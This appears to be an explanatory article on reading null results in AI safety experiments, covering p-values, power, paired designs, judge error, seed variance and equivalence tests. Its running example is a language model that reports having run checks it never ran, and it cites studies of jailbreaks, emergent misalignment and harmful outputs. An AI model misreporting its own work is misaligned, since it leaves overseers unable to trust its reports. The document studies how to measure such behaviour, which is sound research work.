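# How to read a null result when an alignment technique seems not to work

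## What a null result says and the ways it can arise

A null result is an experimental result that shows no clear difference between using a method and not using it. Research on AI safety and alignment produces many of them. A researcher may apply a technique that should make a system safer and see little change, or try to make a system misbehave and fail. Someone then has to decide whether the method deserves another attempt, and one null result is usually poor grounds for that decision. Medical statisticians have studied how to interpret null results for decades. Machine learning adds a complication, because experimenters must choose many settings for each method, and a good idea can fail if they choose badly.

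Suppose a language model, a program trained on a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, sometimes reports having run checks that it never ran. A team tries to correct this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on a small set of chosen examples, in this case honest reports. The team must first set the hyperparameters, the settings that training does not learn, such as how far each example shifts the model and how many times training passes through the data. The team then gives 300 prompts to the fine-tuned model and 300 to the original model, which serves as the baseline for comparison. The original model misreports its checks on 60 prompts (20%) and the fine-tuned model on 51 (17%).

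The rate fell by three percentage points. A standard test for comparing two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.34, and the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 9.2 points to a rise of 3.2. Most researchers would write "not significant", and many would add that the training did not work.

### Reading the p-value and the interval

The p-value here is calculated on the assumption that fine-tuning changed nothing. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines a p-value as the probability of a discrepancy at least as large as the observed one if every assumption behind the calculation were correct. In the example, if fine-tuning had no effect and the other assumptions held, chance would produce a gap of three points or more, in either direction, in about 34 of every 100 such experiments. The data are therefore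 unsurprising if the method is useless. This does not mean there is a 34% probability that the method is useless, because the calculation already assumed that it was.

A large p-value also doesn't favour "no effect" over other effect sizes. The team can rerun the test with any other effect size in place of zero. For example, it could test a fall of six points, from 20% to 14%, which would remove almost a third of the misbehaviour. The observed fall of three points is midway between zero and six, so this test also gives a p-value of about 0.34. The result therefore fits a useful method as well as it fits a useless one, and it fits a fall of three points best.

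A 95% confidence interval combines the results of all such tests by including every effect size whose p-value exceeds 0.05. The "95%" describes the procedure. Over many valid experiments, 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect, though any single interval either contains it or does not. The team's interval ranges from fine-tuning removing nearly half of the misbehaviour to making the model worse, which the p-value alone does not show.

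Researchers who declare an effect whenever p falls below 0.05 can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is declaring an effect that does not exist, which happens in about 5% of tests of methods with no effect. A false negative is missing an effect that does exist. How often this happens at the 0.05 threshold depends on the size of the true effect and the amount of data. A test's power is its chance of avoiding a false negative. If the team had used 3,000 prompts per model and seen the same 20% and 17%, the p-value would have been about 0.003 and the interval would have run from a fall of 5.0 points to a fall of 1.0.

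Confusing "not significant" with "no effect" has caused harm in medicine. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial that compared the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, an older treatment, in patients with bleeding varices. The investigators reported a calculation that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100, so they had only a 5% chance of a significant result even if the difference they considered worthwhile was real. They concluded that the two treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. The confusion had larger consequences for clot-dissolving drugs given after a heart attack. Only five of 24 trials, mostly of streptokinase, reached significance, yet the trials taken together showed a 22% reduction in mortality. The non-significant results long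 delayed recognition of streptokinase's value.

Thirty years later, this misreading is still the norm in at least one field, psychology. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, coded 599 articles and estimated that 76% to 85% of those discussing a non-significant finding treated it as the absence of an effect. That count includes soft phrases such as "the groups were similar", which could be excused. But the estimate for articles that explicitly denied an effect in the whole population is still 54% to 62%. Only 4% to 8% raised the possibility that the effect exists but the study failed to detect it. Reporting confidence intervals helps somewhat. In research on Australian students that Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) review in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, 39%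 read a non-significant result as "no effect" when they saw a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw a confidence interval.

AI experiments can be much smaller than the octreotide trial, because the unit of analysis is sometimes a whole model. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of omissions in medical answers, tested whether the intensity of models' safety training predicted a gap in those answers. The correlation was 0.10 (p = 0.475), but with only five models it would have had to exceed 0.90 to be significant. The interval ran from −0.79 to 0.85, so the data could not show whether there was a relationship, as the paper acknowledges.

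Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) show similar care in *Phantom Gains*, a study of models that train on their own answers, when they test whether such training weakens refusals of harmful requests. A probe with ten prompts suggested a loss of ten points, which disappeared with fifty prompts. Three replicates gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points, so the researchers reported that any change is smaller than about eleven points, rather than that refusals were safe.

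### Three claims of different breadth

Even if more data confirmed that the team's fine-tuning did nothing, "it failed" could mean three things. The narrowest claim is that this implementation had no effect with this model, these training examples, these hyperparameters and these test prompts. A broader claim is that no practical implementation would work here, whatever examples and settings the team chose. The broadest is that training on honest reports does not make this or any other language model report honestly.

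The experiment directly tests only the narrowest claim, because people can only run a particular implementation of a technique. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, point out that implementations are usually more complex than the abstract methods they are based on, and that nobody has a clear account of how results on one collection of datasets carry over to another. To claim that no affordable version works, the team would need evidence about versions it did not try, such as results from a search through many settings. To claim that the technique itself does not work, it would need to see competent implementations fail across several models and tasks, or have an argument for why the technique cannot work.

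Xu and colleagues distinguish these claims in their main finding. They put one 8-billion-parameter model through three rounds of self-training, about 270 updates in total, and looked for gains on problems the original model almost never solved. Self-training improved at most two of 22 such problems, while training on a stronger model's answers improved eight to eleven. They conclude that "*this* regime does not expand, not that self-training cannot", because other researchers train for much longer. Even this narrow conclusion depends on a small set of problems and a single family of models.

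A negative result can also be based on a different comparison from the one the reader has in mind. *Position* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024) defines a negative result in machine learning as a failure to reject the hypothesis that a proposed method does no better than existing methods on a relevant set of problems. A safety technique could fail by that standard while clearly working better than no treatment. Such a result helps someone choose between methods, but it gives no reason to think the technique has no effect.

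### The assumptions that come with every test

Philosophers of science call the general form of this difficulty the Duhem–Quine problem. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, Duhem argued early in the twentieth century that a physicist can never test one hypothesis alone. To derive a prediction, the physicist must combine the hypothesis with other beliefs, including beliefs about how the instruments work. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the other beliefs is false, but the experiment does not show which. Duhem confined the argument to physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, W. V. O. Quine later extended it to all knowledge, and most philosophers now accept that it holds across the sciences.

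Let T be the claim that training on honest reports reduces false ones, and let A₁ to Aₙ be the auxiliary assumptions, such as that the training code works, the examples are good, the model is capable enough to learn from them, and the grader recognises a false report. The fine-tuning team expected a visible fall in false reports because T and the A's together imply one. When no fall appears, the team can conclude only that T or at least one of the A's is false. Together, the A's can easily be less certain than T. If there are five, all independent and each 90% likely to hold, the chance that all five hold is only 59%.

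Greenland and colleagues stress that even a p-value tests the entire statistical model, including its assumptions about how the researchers collected the data and chose what to report. The team's p-value of 0.34 assumes that the 600 answers are independent. If the 300 prompts are really 30 prompts in ten slightly different wordings, the interval should be wider than the one the team calculated.

Taken too far, the argument would make every technique immune to failure, since its supporters could always blame an auxiliary assumption. Laudan, in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, objects that this confuses what is logically possible with what is reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two examples from astronomy, one where blaming an auxiliary was right and one where it was wrong. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory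 and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, but nobody found it. Newton's theory was at fault, and general relativity eventually replaced it. Both proposals were reasonable at the time, because each identified a particular assumption and predicted what observers should see if it was wrong. Someone defending a failed safety technique should likewise say which part of the implementation was faulty and what results to expect if that is so, rather than just claim that it was implemented badly.

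### Six explanations of the same null

The simplest explanation of the team's result is too little data. Perhaps fine-tuning brought the true rate down to 14%, and 300 prompts per model were too few to show it reliably. The team also trained only once, from one random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of training), so its p-value doesn't reflect how much results vary between training runs. When Xu and colleagues repeated one form of self-training with three seeds, accuracy changed by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points.

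A null result can also arise because the model received little or none of the intervention. A fault in the code may have dropped most of the examples, or the updates may have been so small that the model barely changed. The experiment is then weak evidence about the technique, like a drug trial in which the patients never took the pills.

If the model did change, the test may not have detected it. The grader might miss the subtler false reports, or the prompts might be so easy that both models score alike. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) describes a related problem, in which a language model can fail a test because of a demand unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, asking a model to state whether a sentence is grammatical tests its ability to give explicit verdicts as well as its grasp of grammar.

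Too little tuning is the explanation most particular to machine learning. The team tried a single set of hyperparameters, and another might have worked. Forde and Paganini (2019), in *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning*, treat hyperparameters, datasets and starting conditions as nuisance parameters, a physicist's term for quantities that affect a measurement but aren't what is being measured. Unless researchers pin them down, they argue, an experiment may be unable to detect the effect it was designed to find. They were criticizing unfounded claims of improvement, but the same problem weakens claims of failure. It is worst when the failed method appears only as the baseline in a paper that promotes a competitor, since, as Herrmann and colleagues note, authors often know their own method much better than the ones they compare it with.

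The team may also have chosen the wrong model size or setting. A small model may be unable to keep track of which checks it has run, and so be unable to learn from examples of honest reporting, while a larger model might learn from them right away. The remaining explanation is that the team did everything properly and training on honest reports does not reduce false ones.

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and a true absence of effect becomes more credible only as the others become less so. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer where an illness is from the state of the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel. An AI researcher is somewhere in between. Researchers can inspect their training pipeline, count the examples that went in, and test the grader on reports they know to be false, but they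 have no comparable way to check the hyperparameters they never tried or the larger model they could not afford.

### What each mistake costs

How much of this checking a null result deserves depends on the consequences of misreading it. If the team drops a method that works, and the true effect is at the favourable end of the interval, it gives up a cut of nearly half in the model's false reports. Other teams that hear "we tried it and it does nothing" may never test the method themselves.

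In the reverse case, a tester tries an attack on the model, and misbehaviour rises from 17% to 20%. The p-value is again about 0.34, and the interval now allows a rise of up to 9.2 points. If the developer records that the attack failed and releases the model, anyone who finds the attack may be able to use it, so here the harm falls on people outside the laboratory. *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how language models adapt to a user's state, reports a real case of this kind. Under one set of instructions the models committed six safety failures in 72 cases, against one in 72 without them, a difference of 6.9 points (interval −0.6 to +15.7, p = 0.116). The paper claims neither that the instructions are harmful nor that they are safe, and a developer who took the p-value as evidence of safety would be ignoring most of that interval.

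Altman and Bland saw the same asymmetry in public health. They thought it usually reasonable to withhold a new treatment until there is positive evidence for it, but they doubted that missing evidence justifies inaction when the question is whether something endangers the public. Their examples included the possible spread of bovine spongiform encephalopathy from cows, which was unresolved at the time. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, applies the principle to AI, arguing that a safety claim needs more evidence when the failures it rules out are more severe and irreversible. For rare harms, that standard can require more evidence than testing can provide. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives a frequency of harm below which even a spotless result from the largest test the budget allows is not informative evidence of safety.

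## How large an effect the experiment could have detected

Too little data is the easiest of the six explanations to check, because a team can calculate power, the chance of detecting a real effect, before running the experiment. Power always refers to a particular effect size, so the same experiment can be very likely to detect a large effect and very unlikely to detect a small one.

### The calculation for two proportions

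Let p₁ be the original model's true rate of false reports, p₂ the fine-tuned model's, and δ the fall from p₁ to p₂. Each arm of the experiment, meaning each of the two models, answers n prompts. The standard error of the observed difference, which measures how far chance typically moves it from the true difference, is

SE = √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}

With rates of 20% and 17% and 300 prompts per arm, the standard error is about 3.2 percentage points.

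At the 0.05 threshold, a difference counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, here 6.2 points. If the team repeated the experiment many times, the observed falls would form a bell curve centred on δ. For 80% of them to clear the threshold, δ has to exceed it by another 0.84 standard errors, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. This gives the minimum detectable effect:

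δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × SE

For the team that is about 9 points, or nearly half of all false reports. (The exact figure is closer to 8.3, since the standard error shrinks a little as the rate falls.) Solving for n instead gives the number of prompts each arm needs:

n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

Because δ is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many prompts. The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates the number of prompts needed, and can estimate it by simulation when the results for different models are correlated.

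| True rate after fine-tuning | Power with 300 prompts per arm | Prompts per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 16% | 2,600 |
| 15% | 37% | 900 |
| 14% | 50% | 610 |
| 11% | 87% | 250 |

If fine-tuning really cut false reports from 20% to 15%, the team would have missed it almost two times in three. The usual standard of 80% power is only a convention, and it means missing a real effect of the target size one time in five. Someone testing whether an attack works may want to miss less often. Raising the power from 80% to 95% takes about two-thirds more prompts.

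### Shared prompts, repeated answers and rewordings

The formula assumes that the two models answer separate sets of prompts. If both answer the same prompts, the team can compare them prompt by prompt, which removes the variation caused by some prompts being harder than others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this wherever possible. The variance of the difference between models A and B is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B), so the comparison becomes more precise the more the models tend to fail on the same prompts.

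Suppose the fine-tuned model misreported on 40 of the 60 prompts where the original model did. Then only the original misreported on 20 prompts, and only the fine-tuned model did on 11. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, uses only these 31 disagreements. The p-value drops from 0.34 to about 0.11, and the minimum detectable effect from 9 points to about 5. If the overlap were 48 prompts, the same totals of 60 and 51 would give a p-value of about 0.02, so readers can't work out the paired result from the totals alone.

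A language model also chooses its words partly at random, so it may misreport on a prompt once and not the next time. Sampling several answers per prompt averages out some of this noise. Miller's formula for paired data includes the number of answers:

n = 2.8² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance across prompts in the true difference between the models, σ_A² is the average variance among model A's answers to a single prompt, and K_A is the number of answers sampled from model A for each prompt. In Miller's example, with 198 prompts, ω² = 1/9 and both σ² terms equal to 1/6, going from one answer per prompt to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited answers would still leave it at 6.6 points, because only more prompts can reduce the contribution of ω².

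How much this helps depends on which kind of noise is larger. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and separated two kinds of noise. "Prediction noise" is the variation among a model's answers to one question, and "data noise" is the variation that comes from testing on one sample of questions rather than another. Their variances add up to the total variance. In paired comparisons, prediction noise was usually larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise.

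Repeated sampling is worthwhile because it lets an experiment detect smaller differences. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of two models that score around 50% needs a gap of 11 points to reach p < 0.05. Either pairing or averaging over repeated answers lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. These are thresholds for significance, and the effects detectable with 80% power are about 1.4 times as large. Wang's data cover only tests of correctness, so the gains may be different for false reports or refusals.

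Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, as a shortcut for removing prediction noise. Doing so changes the behaviour under test and may only replace that noise with noise from another source. Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, are consistent with this warning, since data noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

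Rewording existing prompts adds less statistical power than writing new ones, because results from different wordings of the same prompt tend to be correlated. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between results within it. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If the team's 300 prompts are 30 prompts in ten wordings each, even a correlation of 0.1 leaves only about 158 effective prompts. A correlation of 0.5 leaves 55, and the smallest fall the team could then detect would be roughly 17 points, from 20% to 3%.

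Corrections of this size occur in real tests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and Miller found that allowing for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost on Large R Files* (2026), models attempted each of 36 tasks 13 times, and the design effects ranged from 2.4 to 12.4. A design effect of 13 would have meant that the repeats added no information. One remedy is to calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does.

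### Errors by an automated judge

Teams often use another language model to grade the answers. Let TPR be the share of false reports that this judge catches, and FPR the share of honest reports that it wrongly flags. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, start from the relation

measured rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate

Subtracting one model's measured rate from the other's cancels the false positive rate (FPR) and leaves the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR, where TPR is the judge's true positive rate. Suppose the judge flags 85% of false reports and 5% of honest ones. A true fall from 20% to 15% then appears as a fall from 21% to 17%, and the team needs about 1,500 prompts per arm to detect it, instead of 900 with a perfect judge. Dividing the measured difference by 0.8 corrects its size but does not restore the power, because the standard error grows by the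 same factor. The team must also estimate the judge's error rates from a limited number of human labels. Feng and colleagues found a significant loss of power compared with an ideal test that uses the exact rates.

This arithmetic assumes that the judge errs equally often on both models. Fine-tuning may change a model's style, and a judge that finds the new style more convincing could miss more of its false reports. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that prestige cues shifted AI annotations by 12 to 13 points and context changes shifted them by 69 to 85. Errors like these can shrink, exaggerate or reverse an effect.

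Adding more prompts does not correct for a biased judge. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) studied 95% confidence intervals that ignore the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. As the sample grew, the intervals contained the true value less often because they narrowed around the wrong number. High agreement with human graders is not enough either. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found that tests on raw judge scores produced too many false positives even where agreement was "almost perfect", and recommends correcting the analysis with a subset of answers that people have labelled.

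### When the training run is the unit

Everything so far concerns how precisely a team can measure models that already exist. That is enough for deciding whether to release one particular fine-tuned model. But the team wants to know whether training on honest reports works, and another run with a different seed would have produced a somewhat different model. Each training run therefore counts as one observation when the claim is about the method.

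Suppose the team compares training on honest reports with training on an equal number of ordinary answers, and does three runs of each. If rates of false reports vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, the runs alone contribute a standard error of

4 × √(1/3 + 1/3) = 3.3 points

The standard error can't go below this, however many prompts the team uses. Wang explains that the randomness in fresh answers is independent from prompt to prompt, so it tends to average out, but a single training seed can shift the results on many prompts together.

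The minimum detectable effect is about 12 points. Multiplying 3.3 by 2.8 would give about 9, but that is too optimistic because the team has to estimate the variation between runs from only six models, which raises the cut-off for significance from 1.96 standard errors to 2.78. Detecting a 5-point fall would take around eleven runs per arm, even with unlimited prompts.

A standard deviation of 4 points is plausible for safety measurements. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small models five times, changing only the random seed, and measured the share of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case the share ranged from 73% to 82%, so a researcher who trained only once could have obtained either figure. For five runs, that range corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4 points.

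The result also depends on the base model, which comes from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave the same safety training to models from repeated pretraining runs. The choice of pretraining data explained about half of the variation in how often the safety training failed, the pretraining run about a third, and the order of examples in the later training the rest, although the intervals around these shares are wide. Few teams can repeat pretraining, so most results apply to the particular base model the team used.

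Some effects appear in one run and not in the next. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested twelve open-source models for emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. Only two of the models showed it consistently across seeds. For most of the others, a single run would be weak evidence for or against the effect.

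Cost usually limits the number of runs. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) repeats most of its experiments with three seeds and reports the mean. *SHARD* (2026), which presents a safety-training method, samples new answers from its trained models because retraining every model from several seeds was too expensive. It acknowledges that this does not substitute for retraining. Resampling measures only prediction noise, so a small spread is not evidence that a second training run would give the same result.

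### How much power published tests have

In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), Card, Henderson and colleagues estimated the smallest improvements that the test sets in GLUE, then a popular collection of language tasks, could reliably detect. On MRPC, which had 1,725 test items, a new model had to beat the best existing one by about 1.6 points for the test to have 80% power. Papers that claimed a new record on MRPC reported an average gain of 0.6 points over their baselines. Card and colleagues predicted that only 46% of the published comparisons they examined had adequate power.

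They also point out that when power is low, significant results tend to overestimate the effect. In the fine-tuning experiment, with 300 prompts per arm, only a fall of more than 6.2 points counts as significant. If the true fall is 3 points, any significant result overestimates it at least twofold. A second team that takes a published 6-point fall at face value would plan for 610 prompts per arm, believing this gave it 80% power. Its power to detect the true 3-point fall would be about 27%, so it would most likely report that the method does not replicate.

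The problem is worse for safety tests because the behaviour they look for is often rare. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs, a security company's research lab, estimated how often each of eight test suites would detect a halving of harmful outputs, from 1% of prompts to 0.5%, using a one-sided test that looks only for a fall. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. It was 22.6% for AdvBench and 18.7% for HarmBench, the two most widely cited sets of adversarial prompts.

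Power is low because there are few harmful outputs. On AdvBench's 520 prompts, a model with a 1% harm rate would produce about five, and a model with half that rate would produce two or three. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. Detecting it with 80% power takes about 3,700 prompts per arm with a one-sided test and 4,670 with a two-sided one, and the formula for two proportions gives the same numbers. At a harm rate of 8%, half of the suites have enough power.

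These percentages differ between suites only because the suites have different numbers of prompts, so they do not rank the suites by quality. The harm rates are Kaur's assumptions. XSTest uses safe prompts to reveal needless refusals, and SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions, so neither measures harmful output directly. The audit also treats prompts as independent, which probably overstates the power of suites built from templates. Its conclusion applies to comparisons between two models. Determining whether a clean result can show that one model's harm rate is low requires a separate calculation, with different sample sizes.

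### Why observed power adds nothing

After a null result, researchers sometimes calculate power from the effect they observed. The team would treat its 3-point fall as the true effect and find that its experiment had 16% power. Hoenig and Heisey (2001) show in *The Abuse of Power* that power calculated this way adds no information beyond the p-value, so it doesn't explain the null result.

Let z be the observed difference divided by its standard error. For a two-sided test at the 0.05 threshold, the p-value and observed power both depend only on z, and observed power is approximately Φ(|z| − 1.96), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The team's z of 0.95 gives a p-value of 0.34 and observed power of 16%, and every other experiment with that p-value from the same kind of test has the same observed power. A result exactly at the threshold has observed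 power of about 50%, and non-significant results always fall below that, so nobody can use high observed power to argue that a null result from such a test is convincing.

Treating higher observed power as a sign that a null result is better evidence for "no effect" leads to a contradiction. Suppose two laboratories test the same number of prompts and both see a non-significant fall of 3 points, but the Oslo laboratory has less noisy data than the Lima one. Oslo's p-value is lower, so its data are stronger evidence against "no effect". Yet Oslo's observed power is higher, so by this reasoning its null result would also be better evidence for "no effect".

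The true effect can be larger than a minimum detectable effect calculated after the experiment. The team had more than 80% power to detect a 9-point fall and found nothing significant, but its confidence interval extends to a fall of 9.2 points. Hoenig and Heisey construct an example in which the power to detect an effect is 97% and the 95% interval still includes that effect. This can happen because the interval takes account of the difference the experiment found, while the power calculation uses only the design and the noise.

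Researchers can still legitimately calculate power after the data are in, provided they don't take the effect size from the result. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) repeats earlier warnings against extending the criticism of observed power to every such analysis. Kaur's audit, for example, applies an assumed effect to existing suites. Such a calculation shows what a design can detect and helps researchers decide whether to repeat the experiment at a larger size.

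To interpret its existing result, the team should report the 3-point fall with its confidence interval and the number of distinct prompts and training runs. It should also state the smallest fall that would have changed its decision, which it should have set in advance. If that threshold was 5 points, the interval includes both no effect and effects large enough to matter, so the experiment does not justify dropping the method. To claim that any effect is too small to matter, the team would need an interval narrow enough to exclude every effect of 5 points or more, which is the basis of an equivalence test.

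## Equivalence tests: showing that an effect is too small to matter

Unlike an ordinary significance test, which assumes no effect, an equivalence test assumes that the effect is large enough to matter. A researcher may call the effect negligible only if the data contradict that assumption. With little data, the result is usually "equivalence not shown", which is harder to misread than "not significant".

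The usual equivalence test is the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST. Schuirmann described it in 1987 for checking that two versions of a drug deliver the same amount to the body. Lakens (2017) explains it for psychologists in *Equivalence Tests*.

### Two tests and one interval

The researcher begins by choosing a margin, Δ, which Lakens bases on the smallest effect of interest. The fine-tuning team would change its decision for a fall of 5 points in false reports, so its margin is 5 points in either direction. Let d be the true fall, which is negative if false reports rise. The team then states two null hypotheses:

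- d ≥ 5, meaning that training removes enough false reports to matter
- d ≤ −5, meaning that training adds enough false reports to matter

The team tests each hypothesis at the 0.05 level. If it rejects both, it can conclude that the true effect lies between −5 and 5 points and call the two models equivalent within 5 points.

The team observed a fall of 3 points with a standard error of 3.2. That is 8 points away from a 5-point rise, or about 2.5 standard errors, so the team can reject a harmful rise (p = 0.006). But it is only 2 points away from a 5-point fall, or 0.6 standard errors, so the team can't reject a useful fall (p = 0.26). Equivalence requires both tests to succeed, so the overall p-value is the larger of the two, and the result is inconclusive.

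The 90% confidence interval gives the same answer as the two tests with less work. It extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the observed difference, and it lies entirely inside the margin exactly when both tests reject. The team's interval runs from a fall of 8.2 points to a rise of 2.2, so it extends past the margin on the side where the technique helps.

The risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is at most 5%, even though the test uses a 90% interval instead of the usual 95%. The true effect cannot be both a large fall and a large rise, so at most one of the two null hypotheses is true, and the test of that one has a 5% error rate. *Introduction to Equivalence Testing with TOSTER*, a guide to a software package for these tests, describes this as a long-run guarantee about the procedure.

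The team's experiment was very unlikely to show equivalence. Even if both models had misreported on 60 of their 300 prompts, the 90% interval would have run from −5.4 to +5.4 points, which is still too wide. A team that plans to claim "no meaningful effect" should check whether its experiment could show equivalence before it collects data.

### Four possible outcomes

A significance test and an equivalence test can each succeed or fail, which gives four combinations. All four occur in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), which tested six models with and without three scaffolds, programs that wrap a language model in extra steps such as tool use or self-criticism. The comparison used four safety benchmarks and 60,112 scored answers. Before collecting data, Gringras registered an equivalence margin of 2 points, considering this the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision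 to deploy a model.

| Outcome | Comparison with direct prompting | Change in safe answers, in points (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Different and equivalent | ReAct, all benchmarks together | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.3) |
| Different, not equivalent | ReAct on XSTest/OR-Bench | −5.2 (−6.4 to −4.1) |
| Equivalent, no difference found | ReAct on BBQ | −0.2 (−0.7 to +0.3) |
| Neither | Map-reduce on sycophancy | +0.2 (−1.5 to +2.1) |

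ReAct lets a model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools, and map-reduce splits a question into parts and combines the answers. XSTest/OR-Bench checks whether a model refuses the right requests, BBQ measures social bias, and the sycophancy test measures whether a model agrees with the user's opinions.

The first row contains no contradiction, though it often confuses readers. ReAct very probably lowers the overall rate of safe answers, but by an amount too small to matter under the chosen margin. The multi-agent scaffold, in which a second copy of the model criticizes the first, gave the same combination of results. The fine-tuning team would have found this combination too if it had used 3,000 prompts per model and seen the same rates of 20% and 17%. The p-value would have been 0.003 and the 90% interval a fall of 1.4 to 4.6 points, which would mean that the training works,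 but by less than the team would act on.

The data in the last row cannot settle either question. The map-reduce estimate is closer to zero than ReAct's +0.3 on the same benchmark, but it is weaker evidence that the effect is too small to matter, because its interval extends just past the margin. ReAct's interval, from −1.1 to +1.7, fits inside the margin.

Of the twelve comparisons between a scaffold and direct prompting on a single benchmark, four were equivalent. The other eight, labelled "not equivalent", include two kinds of result. ReAct's interval on XSTest/OR-Bench lies entirely beyond the margin, so that loss is large enough to matter. The multi-agent scaffold raised resistance to sycophancy by 2.1 points, with an interval from 0.9 to 3.3, so the gain is real but could be smaller or larger than the 2-point margin.

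Pooling can also make large effects look like equivalence. The multi-agent scaffold's overall change of −0.8 points combines a fall of 7.6 on BBQ with a rise of 4.1 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The near-zero map-reduce result on sycophancy averages even larger changes in opposite directions, since Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points while Llama 4 gained 18.8. An equivalence test applies only to the average it was run on, so someone deploying one of those models needs the result for that model.

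### When only one direction matters

Researchers often need only one of the two tests. They can use a non-inferiority test to check whether a new treatment is worse than the old one by more than a margin, regardless of how much better it might be. A developer could use one to check that safety training has not made a model much less helpful.

The fine-tuning team rejected a 5-point rise in false reports, so it can already claim non-inferiority, meaning that training did no harm of that size. To drop the method, it has to show that the benefit is less than 5 points, and the other one-sided test, which checks this, failed. If the training has no effect, about 790 prompts per arm would give that test 80% power.

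For an attack, the relevant change is a rise in misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves on 17% of prompts and the developer wants to rule out an increase of 2 percentage points or more. If the attack does nothing, the test needs about 4,400 prompts per arm for 80% power.

### How many prompts an equivalence claim needs

To show equivalence in both directions, the team needs more data than for a one-sided test. If both models have the same true rate p, the number of prompts per arm for 80% power is

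n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 2p(1 − p) / Δ²

With p = 20% and Δ = 5 points, n is about 1,100. The formula uses 1.28 where an ordinary power calculation uses 0.84, because an equivalence test can fail when the estimate is either too high or too low. The permitted 20% failure rate is split into 10% on each side, and 90% of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean.

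This figure assumes the true effect is exactly zero. If training lowers false reports by 2 points, the true effect is only 3 points from the edge of the margin, and the team needs about 2,100 prompts per arm. As the true effect approaches the margin, the number of prompts needed grows without limit.

Testing both models on the same prompts reduces the cost. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, works out the savings for compression, which stores a model's weights with less precision so that it runs more cheaply. Developers often describe the loss of accuracy as negligible, and Singh treats this as an equivalence claim that requires a certain number of test items. For paired data, the variance depends on the discordance rate, the share of items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Singh's formula is

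n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × discordance rate / Δ²

One of Singh's experiments compared two compressed versions of the same model on 1,000 arithmetic problems. The versions disagreed on 17.7% of the problems, but their scores differed by only 0.58 points because each was right in about half of those cases. By the formula, showing equivalence within 2 points requires 2,730 problems, nearly three times as many as the experiment used.

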